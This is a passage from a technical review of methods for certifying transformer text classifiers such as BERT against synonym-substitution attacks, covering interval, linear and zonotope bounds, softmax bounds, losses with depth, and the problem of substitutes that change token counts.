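The main experiments used transformers with one to three layers and four attention heads, trained from scratch on SST and Yelp reviews. Their vectors had 256 numbers in the attention layers and 512 in the feed-forward layers. Shi and colleagues also removed the division by the standard deviation from the normalisation steps, which tightened the bounds with little effect on accuracy. The table gives average results on ten SST sentences, using Euclidean distance. The certified radius is the largest ε for which the method can prove that moving one embedding by up to ε does not change the prediction. The last column gives the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the prediction.

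| Layers | Certified radius, intervals | Certified radius, linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Each extra layer makes the interval radius about 600 to 700 times smaller. The linear radius also shrinks, but much more slowly, and the last column barely changes. Since the networks do not become much easier to fool, most of the decline must come from looser bounds. The effect is stronger on Yelp, where the certified radius with three layers is only 7 percent of the distance to the nearest word that changes the prediction. Shi and colleagues left out BERT because it was too hard to bound tightly.

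### Zonotopes

A zonotope also preserves the dependence between quantities by writing them all in terms of the same unknowns. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses the standard definition, a centre plus a weighted sum of unknowns e₁, e₂, …, each between −1 and 1. If u = 2 + e₁ and v = 1 + e₁, then u − v is exactly 1. Intervals would show only that u − v lies between −1 and 3.

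Linear layers turn one zonotope into another without any loss. Products do cause a loss. Take x = 2 + e₁ and y = 1 + e₂. Then

xy = 2 + e₁ + 2e₂ + e₁e₂

The last term is not linear, but it lies between −1 and 1, so a new unknown e₃ can replace it. The zonotope now allows values from −2 to 6, while the true range is 0 to 6. Every such step adds unknowns, so a practical verifier must occasionally merge some of them, which loses more precision.

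*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) developed this approach into a verifier called DeepT. Its "multi-norm" zonotopes can also represent balls, which ordinary zonotopes describe poorly because they combine independent unknowns. The paper reports certified radii 28 times larger on average than the previous best.

DeepT also certifies transformers against synonym attacks in which the adversary may replace every word of a long sequence. This is much closer to certifying B(x) than certifying against the movement of one embedding inside a ball. DeepT certified a high share of sequences for which checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. The proof still relies on every substitution leaving the other words in their places. Reproducing all the experiments requires a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory,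 according to the software's documentation.

### Looseness and depth

Errors build up because the average gap between the planes that bound xy is proportional to the product of the widths of x's and y's intervals. If earlier layers double both widths, the gap quadruples. Self-attention also mixes positions, so altering a single word makes every position uncertain from the second layer on.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *GaLileo*, measured the effect in networks of up to 12 layers. They also proposed a tighter bound for the softmax. Shi and colleagues split the softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, and each step adds error. GaLileo bounds it in one step with a linear function of all the scores. It can choose the slope for each score separately because each attention weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score, which makes the one-step bound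 feasible.

The next table gives the average certified radii that Zhang and colleagues measured for one altered word, in networks whose vectors have 128 numbers.

| Layers | SST, Shi and colleagues' method | SST, GaLileo | Yelp, Shi and colleagues' method | Yelp, DeepT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.337 | 0.137 | 0.194 |
| 6 | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.0056 | 0.088 |
| 12 | 0.0037 | 0.0047 | not reported | 0.025 |

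Going from 3 to 12 layers makes the certified radii on SST 70 to 90 times smaller. GaLileo's softmax bound helps more in deeper networks, but it slows the decline only slightly. On Yelp, DeepT's radii shrink far less.

In these figures, DeepT's radius is 1.4 times that of Shi and colleagues' method at three layers and 16 times at six, so an average such as DeepT's factor of 28 depends on which depths it includes. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepT as more efficient than the older method but no better in its results. The Yelp measurements contradict both claims, since DeepT certified larger radii and took longer. DeepT has a fast variant, so the two groups may have been referring to different settings.

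Altering more words shrinks the certified radius, much as adding layers does. In a three-layer SST network, GaLileo's radius fell from 0.337 for one word to 0.149 for two and 0.047 for five. Part of this drop occurs because Zhang and colleagues chose the words with the smallest individual radii. The drop still matters because the adversary in the word-substitution problem is allowed to alter every word that has a synonym.

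*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an even steeper decline in a synthetic four-layer transformer. Passing zonotopes through the network layer by layer certified 12.5 percent of the test queries at the second layer and none at the third. An alternative method avoided this collapse. It approximated the whole stack of layers with a single linear function around the original input and bounded the remaining error separately. The share it certified was within 7.5 percentage points of what random sampling and attacks suggested was achievable. But the error bound contains a constant that compounds across layers, and the test used only five samples, so the result is little evidence of how the method would perform on a network like BERT.

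### Choosing better planes

Two papers from 2026 tighten the bounds on xy. Shi and colleagues' planes touch the surface along the edge where x is smallest, but an equally valid pair touches it where x is largest:

u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y ≤ xy ≤ l_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·l_y

For the rectangle above, the new upper bound is x + 2y − 2, which is tighter than the old one at some points and looser at others. At the corner (2, 1), where the true value is 2, the new bound gives 2 and the old one gives 8. At (−1, 3), where the true value is −3, the new bound gives 3 and the old one gives −3.

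Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, call their method BuFFeT. Always using the lower of the two upper planes would be best, but the result has a fold in it, and the number of pieces would grow exponentially through the network. Writing U₁ and U₂ for the two planes, they express the folded surface with a ReLU:

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)

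Verifiers for simpler networks have good linear bounds for ReLUs. Replacing the ReLU with one of these bounds gives (1 − α)·U₁ + α·U₂, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Setting α = 0 gives U₁, which is Shi and colleagues' plane, and setting α = 1 gives U₂. With α = 0.5, the upper bound in the example becomes 2x + 0.5y + 0.5. Its largest gap is 3 instead of 6, while its average gap is still 1.5.

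Huang, Wei and colleagues arrived at the same family of planes and proved that every member has the smallest average gap that any plane can have. The average gap therefore can't be used to choose between them. A certificate depends on the gap at the input where the margin is smallest, and nobody knows that input in advance. Both groups therefore optimise the choice of planes. They run the verifier, compute how the final margin bound depends on each α, adjust the values and repeat, much as one trains a neural network. Every intermediate choice is sound, so the verifier can stop as soon as the bound becomes positive. BuFFeT also has a faster version that chooses between α = 0 and α = 1 by a fixed rule.

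The gains are small in shallow networks. For three-layer networks, Huang, Wei and colleagues raised the average certified radius from 0.271 to 0.279 on SST and from 0.130 to 0.142 on Yelp. Their method took up to 100 seconds to check one input at one radius, compared with up to 21 for the older method.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested deeper networks, running 1,400 verification tasks on ten models. For each of SST and Yelp, they used transformers with one, two, three and six layers, and a four-layer TinyBERT, a compact relative of BERT. With one layer, BuFFeT performed about as well as Shi and colleagues' method. In the best cases, its optimised version certified radii 3.6 times as large as that method's with six layers, and about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT. Each task altered only one word within a ball, and the comparison did not include DeepT or GaLileo, so it is unclear whether BuFFeT is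 the most precise method available.

### An exact bound for the softmax

When a verifier works backwards to an attention layer, it needs a lower bound on a weighted sum Σ_j c_j·a_j, where the a_j are the attention weights and the coefficients c_j come from later layers. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to compute the exact minimum of this sum when each score is known only to lie in an interval.

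If all scores but one stay fixed, raising the remaining score moves the sum in only one direction. The minimum therefore occurs with every score at one end of its interval, which leaves 2^K combinations for K tokens. The sum is smallest when the tokens with the smallest coefficients have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. After sorting the tokens by coefficient, it is therefore enough to check the K + 1 places where the scores could switch from high to low.

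Take the three tokens from before, with scores between −1 and 1, and let the coefficients be 0, 1 and 2.

| Tokens with high scores | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| None | 1.000 |
| The first | 0.320 |
| The first two | 0.595 |
| All three | 1.000 |

The exact minimum is 0.320. Using the separate intervals for the weights gives only 0·0.063 + 1·0.063 + 2·0.063 = 0.19, because it ignores that the weights add up to 1.

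Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved that no sound method using only the coefficients and the score intervals can improve on this minimum. Improving this step further requires information that the intervals discard, such as the fact that two scores always rise together.

The experiments used small image classifiers with attention. On a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the new bound raised the share of correctly classified images with a certificate from 20.3 to 77.8 percent at one perturbation size. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 percent at the same perturbation size. The theorem also applies to text, but these experiments do not show how much it would help there.

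### The size of the networks

| Method | Largest text networks tested | Size of the vectors | What the adversary could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 3 layers | 256 | One or two embeddings within a ball |
| GaLileo | 12 layers | 128 to 512 | One to five embeddings within a ball |
| Huang, Wei and colleagues | 3 layers | 256 | Mostly one embedding within a ball |
| BuFFeT | 6 layers; TinyBERT with 4 | 512; 312 for TinyBERT | One embedding within a ball |

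All four used SST and Yelp. GaLileo's tests with several altered words used only three-layer networks. Its 12-layer networks were as deep as the smaller original BERT but much narrower, and their feed-forward layers had only 128 units. Most of the networks also lacked part of BERT's normalisation, as did those in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

A ball around a word's embedding covers a synonym only if it reaches the synonym's embedding. The radii for the 12-layer network on SST were between 0.004 and 0.011. Distances are not strictly comparable between networks, but in Shi and colleagues' three-layer SST network, the nearest word that changed the prediction was on average 0.59 away. A ball of radius 0.01 would probably contain no other word. A verifier can avoid this problem by enclosing the synonyms themselves, as DeepT does, but it still has to propagate the resulting uncertainty through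 every layer.

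## Why do these proofs fail when the number of tokens varies?

Replacing "strength" with "robustness" in "its strength surprised everyone" lengthens BERT's input from six tokens to seven. A proof for six tokens then has the wrong input shape, the wrong position embeddings and the wrong number of terms in every softmax. If the classifier averages its final vectors, the proof also divides by the wrong number.

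### Inputs of different sizes

The smaller BERT represents each token by 768 numbers, so the original sentence is a 6 × 768 matrix and the new one is a 7 × 768 matrix. A box has a lower and an upper limit for every entry, so a box built for the original sentence has no limits for the 768 extra entries. Balls, convex hulls and zonotopes don't help, because they all rely on adding or subtracting inputs, and matrices of different shapes can't be added or subtracted.

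The linear bounds inside the network have the same problem. Shi and colleagues bound each value in the network by a constant plus one term per position:

Λ₁·x₁ + … + Λ_n·x_n + Δ

Here x_k is the embedding at position k, and the verifier computes the coefficients Λ_k and the constant Δ. A proof for six tokens has six sets of coefficients and none for a seventh embedding. Setting the missing coefficients to zero would assume that the seventh token has no effect, which the proof has not established.

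Padding the original sentence to seven rows makes the shapes match, but the attention masks still differ. After the substitution, the separator is at position 7, which the original mask excludes. A proof that keeps the original mask therefore applies to a sentence without its separator, an input the classifier never processes.

### Tokens in new positions

The substitution moves "surprised" from position 4 to position 5, so its input vector changes from E(surprised) + P(4) to E(surprised) + P(5). In Shi and colleagues' set of allowed inputs, the adversary may alter only specified positions, and every other position keeps its original vector. The adversary did not replace "surprised", so the proof covers only the vector with P(4).

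Several substitutions together can shift a later word by many positions. If each of the first 19 words of a text can take one or two tokens, the 20th word can start at any position from 21 to 40. It then has 20 possible input vectors, even if it has no synonyms.

The shift also removes most of the time saved by Shi and colleagues' forward step, because replacing one early word with a synonym that has more tokens changes almost every position.

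### Wrong limits on attention weights

For three tokens with scores between −1 and 1, the limits on each attention weight were 0.063 and 0.787. A fourth token with the same range of scores adds a term to the softmax denominator, which changes the limits to 0.043 and 0.711. A weight of 0.05 is now possible, although it is below the lower limit in the three-token proof.

An extra token invalidates only the lower limit. It always reduces the other weights, so 0.787 remains a valid upper limit as long as the other scores stay within their limits. A synonym with fewer tokens removes a term, which increases the other weights, so the upper limit can fail. Either error can make the final bound wrong, because the network multiplies the weights by values that may be positive or negative.

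A classifier that averages its final token vectors has a similar problem at that step. Suppose the margin between two labels is S/n + b, where S is the sum of the contributions of the n tokens and b is a constant from the last layer. With S = 6, n = 3 and b = −1.8, the margin is 0.2. Adding a fourth token that contributes nothing to S lowers the margin to 6/4 − 1.8 = −0.3, which changes the prediction. If b were zero, changing n alone could not change the sign of the margin. BERT's usual classifier uses only the first token's final vector, so it avoids this problem but not the others.

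### A shortcut that produces a false certificate

A small example shows why a proof cannot keep the length fixed by representing a synonym of several tokens as the average of their vectors when the network processes those tokens separately.

Suppose a single attention step gives every token the same weight, and a text has two tokens with values 4 and 0. The output is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. If the classifier predicts "negative" for outputs below 2.5 and "positive" otherwise, it classifies this text as negative.

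The adversary now replaces the first word with a synonym that splits into two pieces, with values 3 and 5. Their average is 4, the same as the original value, so the shortcut gives an unchanged output of 2 and certifies the text as robust. But the network computes (3 + 5 + 0)/3 ≈ 2.67 and predicts "positive".

A larger box does not solve the problem:

| How the proof represents the synonym | Output |
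|---|---|
| One token with value 4 | 2 |
| One token with any value from 3 to 5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Two tokens with values 3 and 5, as in the network | 2.67 |

The second row covers the values of both pieces and everything in between, but it still excludes the true output, so with a threshold of 2.6 the proof would again issue a false certificate. A single token would need a value of 16/3 (about 5.33) to produce the true output, which is more than either piece has. This is because the original word received half of the attention, while its two replacement tokens together receive two thirds.

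More generally, suppose one word splits into m pieces with average value v, and the other r tokens have average value u. With equal attention weights, the shortcut's error is

(v − u) · r(m − 1) / ((r + m)(r + 1))

In the example, this gives 4 · 1/6 = 2/3. With 19 other tokens instead of one, the error falls to about 0.18, so a single split matters less in a longer text. But an adversary can replace many words. If a text has ten tokens of value 4 and ten of value 0, and each token of value 4 becomes a pair with values 3 and 5, the output rises from 2 to 80/30, which is again about 2.67.

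BERT does not average the pieces of each word before the attention step, so the shortcut would certify a different classifier, one that does.

### Absolute and relative positions

ModernBERT's rotary encoding removes part of the problem. It rotates queries and keys instead of adding position embeddings, so "surprised" has the same input vector at every position.

For one pair of coordinates, let φ be the angle from the query to the key before rotation. The encoding rotates the query at position j by jθ and the key at position m by mθ. The pair's contribution to the score is then

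|q| · |k| · cos(φ + (m − j)θ)

If both tokens move by the same amount, m − j and the score stay the same. The distances in the example change as follows:

| Pair of tokens | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Classification token and "its" | 1 | 1 |
| "surprised" and "everyone" | 1 | 1 |
| "its" and "surprised" | 2 | 3 |
| Classification token and separator | 5 | 6 |

The distance between two tokens stays the same if they are on the same side of the replaced word and changes if they are on opposite sides. The size of the effect depends on θ, which differs between pairs of coordinates. With φ = 0 and vectors of length 1, increasing the distance from 2 to 3 changes the cosine from −0.42 to −0.99 if θ is one radian. If θ is 0.01 radians, the same increase changes the cosine by less than 0.001.

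With ten unchanged tokens on each side of the replaced word, there are 190 pairs of unchanged tokens. A substitution that changes the number of tokens alters at least one input vector in 145 of these pairs under absolute position embeddings, and alters the distance between the tokens in 100 pairs under a relative encoding. Those 100 include every pair that joins the front token to a token after the replaced word, so the changes directly affect a classifier that reads its result from the front token.

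Relative encodings don't solve the softmax problem either. In the first layer, the score between "surprised" and "everyone" stays the same, but the softmax denominator gains a term, so the attention weight changes. From the second layer on, the vectors differ too. A verifier has fewer position effects to account for, but a proof for a fixed length is still unsound when the number of tokens changes.

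### Growth bounds

Fixed length remains a common assumption in recent certification work. Bouri and Saoud limit how quickly each output of a network can change with each input. Their growth bound matrix M has entries M_ij that are at least as large as the absolute value of the derivative ∂F_i/∂x_j everywhere in the input region. If a substitution changes the input from x to x + δ, then

|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij·|δ_j|

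For example, if the entries for two inputs are 0.5 and 0.2, and the inputs change by 1 and −2, the output changes by at most 0.5·1 + 0.2·2 = 0.9. The training loss includes the sum of all entries of M, which pushes the network towards smaller bounds.

The difference δ is defined only if both sentences have the same number of vectors. Bouri and Saoud turn N words into N vectors, which is correct for most of their experiments because those use GloVe, a table with one vector per word. Their formula for a convolutional network gives entries of M that do not grow with sentence length, but this does not help because the inequality still depends on δ.

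They also use the 12-layer BERT to supply input vectors for a convolutional network or an LSTM. The growth bounds then cover only the convolutional network or LSTM. Replacing one word can change all of BERT's output vectors and how many there are, and the method does not limit how much the vectors change. On IMDB, the BERT-based version kept 90.6 percent accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 10.3 percent for BERT without a defence. The 90.6 percent figure and the 84.3 percent "certified robust accuracy" that they report for IMDB are both accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy.

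Bouri and colleagues add a tensor T that bounds the second derivatives. Their limit on the change in output is

Σ_j M_ij·|δ_j| + ½ Σ_j Σ_k T_ijk·|δ_j|·|δ_k|

For any given network, the new bound is never smaller than the one from M alone, because it adds a non-negative term to the same sum. They nevertheless describe the new guarantee as tighter. Any improvement has to come from training, if penalising T also leads to a network with smaller entries in M. A second-order bound could be tighter if its linear term used the actual derivatives at x instead of their worst-case values.

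For LSTMs, the formulas in both papers cover a single reading step, and Bouri and colleagues compute T only for the last step in each reading direction. A certificate for the whole text would have to connect all the steps, and the number of steps depends on the length of the input.

Both papers list fixed length as a limitation, but their example of a variable-length change is deleting a word, not choosing a synonym with more tokens. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, also call word substitutions "length-preserving", although their method, ARC-Tran, is meant for changes of any kind. Word substitutions preserve the number of words, but not necessarily the number of BERT tokens.

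### What verification tools accept as input

General-purpose verification tools are also built for inputs of a fixed size. Many of them are entered in VNN-COMP, an annual competition to prove or refute properties of trained networks within a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, including Agate, which could not handle operations whose output shape depends on the input.

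safeNLP is the only sentence classification benchmark in the competition's overview. It avoids the length problem by leaving the text encoder out of the proof. Sentence-BERT, a relative of BERT, converts each sentence into a vector of fixed size, and the tools verify a small network with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units. The benchmark uses the smallest box around the vectors for variants of each sentence, which were generated by changing characters, words or the whole wording.

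A successful proof shows that the small network gives the correct label to every point in the box. It covers a synonym replacement outside the generated set only if the encoder maps the new sentence into the box. Proving that it does would require a bound on the encoder, where the number of tokens matters again.

In another benchmark, ViT, the tools try to verify transformers with two or three layers that classify images rather than text. These networks cut each 32 × 32 pixel image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Patches 16 pixels wide give four tokens, and patches 8 pixels wide give 16. Changing the pixels' colours never changes the number of tokens.

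The tools read the properties in the language VNN-LIB. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced its second version in December 2025, and every benchmark in the competition's regular track was available in that version in 2026. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) specifies that each declared input has a name, a number type and a shape, which is a list of fixed whole numbers. An input of shape [6, 768] cannot hold a seven-token sentence, so a single declared input cannot describe sentences of varying length.

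The grammar seems to allow two indirect solutions. Roy and colleagues don't discuss either, and nobody seems to have tested them on text classifiers.

One workaround is to declare a separate network for each length and check whether any has a counterexample. The user would have to export the classifier once per length. VNN-LIB lets users mark two networks as equal so that a tool can reuse its bounds, but only if their input shapes match. The tool would therefore have to treat the six-token and seven-token versions as unrelated.

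The other is to pad every sentence to the same length and declare the attention mask as a second input. For the example, the embeddings would have shape [7, 768] and the mask would have shape [7]. The query would then require one of two cases:

- the mask includes six positions and the embeddings lie in the box for six-token sentences; or
- the mask includes seven positions and the embeddings lie in the box for seven-token sentences.

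VNN-LIB can express this with "and" and "or" if the exported network accepts the mask as an input. But it needs a separate inequality for each limit, so one box of this shape takes 10,752 inequalities. If each token-count pattern has its own box, 20 words that can each be one or two tokens long require more than a million boxes.

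## Can all substitutes be made to give inputs of the same length?

All substitutes can be made to give inputs of the same length, but every method drops some substitutes, changes the classifier or multiplies the work. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) gave differing token counts as one reason certified training does not work with BERT. Their other reason was that BERT's activation function is hard to bound because it sometimes falls as its input rises.

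| Remedy | Classifier that the proof covers | Main loss or cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only substitutes with the same token count | Unchanged BERT | All other substitutes | Possible with published verifiers |
| Give every word one vector | A classifier with a new vocabulary | Part of BERT's pre-training | Published for small networks |
| Merge the pieces of each word | A classifier that merges pieces | Retraining | Construction, apparently untested |
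| Give each word a padded slot | A classifier with slots | Shorter texts, looser bounds | Construction, apparently untested |
| Run one proof per token-count pattern | Unchanged BERT | Up to exponentially many proofs | Construction, apparently untested |
| Replace synonyms by a common form before tokenization | BERT behind an encoder | Differences in meaning | Published, with exact results for typing errors |

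### Dropping substitutes of other lengths

The simplest remedy is to run the tokenizer over each substitute set and keep

S′(x, i) = { w ∈ S(x, i) : τ(w) = τ(x_i) }

After filtering, all remaining sentences have the same number of tokens, every word starts at the same position, and truncation always removes the same tokens. Any fixed-length verifier then applies to the unchanged BERT, and the filtering takes almost no time.

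The certificate is sound only for the smaller perturbation set. In "its strength surprised everyone", the filter keeps "power" and drops "robustness" as substitutes for "strength", so the classifier may still misclassify the sentence with "robustness". Words that take several tokens lose the most substitutes. With the token counts in Kokosinskii and Arefyev's English data, a one-token word would keep about 85 percent of its substitutes, while a two-token word would keep at most 15 percent.

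Filtering can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Removing substitutes can raise robust accuracy but can't lower it, and if no word has any substitutes left, certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. Certified accuracy after filtering therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of substitutes that the filter removed.

A deployed classifier can't enforce the filter on an adversary either. It receives only the text with "robustness", which doesn't show that the original word was "strength". It could reject every text that contains a multi-token word, but that would rule out a lot of ordinary writing.

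### Giving every word one vector

With a word-level vocabulary, each word has its own row in the embedding table and always takes one position, so the verifier can cover all of B(x). Words missing from the table share a single "unknown" vector. The proof is still sound as long as it includes that vector wherever a substitute is missing from the table, but the classifier can't tell such words apart.

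Published work on transformer verifiers mostly assumes that all substitutes give inputs of the same length. Shi and colleagues describe each input vector as a word embedding, and the main text of their paper names no tokenizer or synonym filter. Their lists of the most and least important words in restaurant reviews include "decadent" and "boba" as single units, which fits a word-level vocabulary, although a subword vocabulary learned from such reviews could also contain both. The documentation of *DeepT* describes an embedding layer that maps words to vectors and does not mention token counts.

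The BuFFeT experiments are harder to classify because Liu and colleagues also treat each row of the input as a word, but one of their networks, TinyBERT, uses BERT's WordPiece vocabulary, so its rows are tokens. The number of rows never changes in their tests because each test only moves one vector within a ball. They suggest that a certificate for that ball removes the concern about synonym attacks and attacks that vary the tokenization inside it, but it does so only for changes that keep the number of tokens the same.

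One could keep BERT's trained layers and add the missing words to its vocabulary. Only words that have substitutes or serve as substitutes need their own vectors. A name with no synonyms can stay split into pieces because its token count never changes. Covering the whole vocabulary behind Jia and colleagues' synonym list would add about 15 million parameters for every 19,000 new vectors, which is small compared with BERT. Training the new vectors is harder, because BERT's layers were trained to process "robust" followed by "##ness", and a new vector for "robustness" has to work with those layers even if the word is rare in the training data.

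### Training synonyms to lie close together

Once each word has one vector, training can move synonyms closer together so that a small region covers them all. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026) trained such vectors from scratch, using a loss that pulls related words together and pushes unrelated words apart until they are a set distance from each other. They then froze the vectors and trained small transformers on them.

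In the main task, the network reads a sentence about a person's job, education and family and predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The certificate should show that swapping gender words cannot change the prediction. For each sentence, the verifier allows every coordinate of every token's vector to move by up to ε and searches for the largest ε at which a zonotope proof succeeds. The sentence is certified if this ε is at least δ, the largest distance in any coordinate between "male" or "female" and its 50 nearest neighbours. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, the swapped words are insults.

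| Task | Transformer layers | Test accuracy | Share of 50 sentences certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 8 | 88% | 90% |
| Salary | 10 | 88% | 12% |
| Toxic comments | 3 | 95% | 50% |

The fall from 90 to 12 percent could mean that the bounds became looser or that the deeper network really is easier to fool, and the method cannot distinguish the two. The networks also differed in training as well as depth. The 8-layer network switched off 10 percent of its units at random during training, and the 10-layer network only 1 percent.

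The 8-layer result is also sensitive to the threshold. With δ at about 0.0003, five sentences failed, but three of them reached 0.000295, just short of it. Chen and colleagues describe the 50 sentences as held out from training, but also say they drew them from the training set. The networks are also very narrow, with eight numbers per token compared with 768 in the smaller BERT.

The embedding training accounts for most of the success. It brought the gender words within 0.0003 of each other in a space about 3.4 wide. Without this training, "male" and "female" were 0.76 apart and none of the sentences passed. The method comes close to giving all the gender words the same vector, so the network can hardly distinguish them.

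The method does not handle changes in length. The vocabulary is BERT's own and the neighbours are single tokens, so each substitution replaces one token with another. In the toxicity task, the neighbours of whole insults include word pieces such as ##er. Chen and colleagues suggest that a certificate would cover a user who writes "azzhole" instead of "arse", but it would not if the tokenizer splits "azzhole" into more tokens than "arse", which is likely.

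Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, also trained the vectors for robustness, using the convex hull of each word's substitutes. Any point in the hull is a weighted average of the substitutes' vectors:

v̂ = w₁v₁ + … + w_T v_T, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1

Their method, ASCC, adjusts the weights by gradient steps to find a point that the classifier handles badly, then trains the classifier on that point. Most points in the hull are not words, so the search also penalises the entropy of the weights, −Σ w_j log w_j, which steers it towards actual words. For two substitutes, the entropy falls from 0.69 with equal weights to 0.06 with weights of 0.99 and 0.01.

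When Dong and colleagues projected word vectors onto a plane, the hull around a set of substitutes covered on average 29 percent of the area of the smallest box around them. The entropy penalty raised a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 61.6 to 75.7 percent under one attack.

On IMDB, BERT trained with ASCC kept 70.2 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 16.4 percent after ordinary training. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.2 to 77.5 percent. The 70.2 percent is not certified accuracy, because the training and the final test both only search for bad cases.

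A hull of word vectors also requires one vector per substitute. A year earlier, Jones and colleagues had ruled out gradient-based adversarial training for BERT because different changes to a word give different numbers of tokens. Dong and colleagues state that ASCC works with any network whose first layer is a word embedding, but in describing their BERT experiment they do not explain how they handled multi-token words. Leaving those words out of the hull would make the search possible, but BERT would then not be trained against them.

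### Merging the pieces of a word

A classifier can also compute one vector per word from the word's pieces. If word i has the m pieces t₁, …, t_m, the input to the first layer could be

h_i = (E(t₁) + … + E(t_m)) / m + P(i)

where P(i) is now the position embedding for the i-th word. "Robustness" then takes one position, and "surprised" keeps its place.

Researchers have merged pieces for other reasons. Chen and colleagues averaged them to represent insults that BERT's vocabulary lacks. Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni (2020), in *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling*, trained piece vectors whose sum approximates the vector of the whole word, so that "hyper" plus "##parameter" comes close to "hyperparameter". They did this to speed up an attack that compares 30,000 candidate pieces at every step. Neither group certified a classifier against synonyms with different numbers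 of pieces.

The certificate that was false in the earlier example with values 3 and 5 is correct for a network that itself merges the pieces. If the classifier used the original whole-word vectors, an approximation like Xu and colleagues' would not be enough, and the proof would have to enlarge each region by the approximation error.

Averaging discards the order of the pieces, so a word split into a, ##b, ##c gets the same vector as one split into a, ##c, ##b. A small network that reads the pieces in order would avoid this. Either way, the vector depends only on the word, so a program can compute it for every substitute in advance. The verifier then has the same task as with a word-level vocabulary, but the classifier can still build vectors for words it has never seen.

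The merging has to happen before the first attention layer. After that layer, the vectors depend on the neighbouring words and the number of tokens, so averaging them no longer removes the effect of an extra piece.

BERT was trained on separate word pieces, so a version that merges the pieces of each word would need further training. Nobody seems to have measured how much accuracy such a model would lose, or certified one against synonym substitutions.

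### Padding each word to a fixed slot

Another option is to keep the pieces separate but reserve the same number of positions for every word. With three positions per word, "strength" is followed by two padding positions and "robustness" by one, so the next word starts at the same position in both cases.

The slot width can't depend on the original word's substitutes, because the deployed classifier receives only the altered text. The classifier therefore needs one width for all words and a rule for longer words, such as cutting off the extra tokens. A width of three tokens would fit nearly all the substitutes in Kokosinskii and Arefyev's data. But BERT has only 512 positions, two of which hold special tokens. The remaining 510 fit 170 slots, too few for the average film review in BERT-Attack's test collection.

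What remains uncertain is which positions are padding. Give each position l a mask value μ_l, equal to 1 for a real token and 0 for padding. The attention weight becomes

a_jm = μ_m exp(s_jm) / Σ_l μ_l exp(s_jl)

where s_jm is the score between positions j and m. The verifier treats the mask values of the optional positions as unknown. With three real tokens, one optional token and all scores between −1 and 1, the limits are:

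| Token | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three real tokens | 0.043, with the optional token present | 0.787, with it absent |
| The optional token | 0, when absent | 0.711 |

These limits are correct for both lengths, but they are wider than the limits for either length alone. Even if the scores were known exactly, the weights would still be uncertain. For example, if ten real tokens and up to ten optional ones all have the same score, the weight of each real token can be anywhere from 1/20 to 1/10.

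Multiplying by μ works better here than adding an uncertain number between, say, −10,000 and 0 to the score. A tangent to the exponential that stays positive over such a long interval is practically zero throughout it, and so is useless as a lower bound.

The mask values also depend on each other and on the tokens. A slot cannot contain a third piece without a second, and when "robust" is the first piece of "robustness", "##ness" must follow it. Ignoring these dependencies is sound, but it adds combinations of mask values and tokens that no substitute produces.

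The certificate holds for a classifier that uses slots when it makes predictions. Ordinary BERT numbers its tokens without gaps, so a substitution that changes the number of tokens still changes the positions of later words. BERT would probably also need retraining to handle two gaps after most words. One variant avoids the gaps by giving all pieces of the i-th word the same position embedding P(i). Both "robust" and "##ness" would then have position 3, "surprised" would stay at position 4, and a text could have up to 510 words. The model would find it harder to recover the order of the pieces, and the attention mask would still be uncertain.

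### One proof for each token-count pattern

This remedy changes neither BERT nor the substitute sets. It divides B(x) by token-count pattern and runs a separate fixed-length proof for each part:

1. List the token counts that each word's substitutes can have.
2. Choose one count per word, and keep only the substitutes with that count.
3. Run the verifier on the resulting sentences, which all have the same length.
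4. Repeat for every combination of counts, and issue a certificate only if every proof succeeds.

This is sound because every sentence in B(x) has exactly one pattern, so one of the proofs covers it. Each proof also encloses a smaller set than a single proof for all of B(x) would, which makes its bounds tighter. Truncation needs no special handling, since a pattern determines where the text is cut off.

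The difficulty is the number of proofs. The totals below assume 24 seconds per proof, the speed of Shi and colleagues' combined method on small networks. That speed is optimistic for BERT with many altered words.

| Text | Patterns | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| The three-word example | 12 | 5 minutes |
| Five words that can each take one or two tokens | 32 | 13 minutes |
| Twenty such words, at most three replacements | 1,351 | 9 hours |
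| Twenty such words, any number of replacements | 1,048,576 | 291 days |

The proofs are independent, so a thousand machines could finish the last case in seven hours. The procedure can also stop at the first pattern that fails. Running an attack first makes sense too, since a successful attack rules out a certificate.

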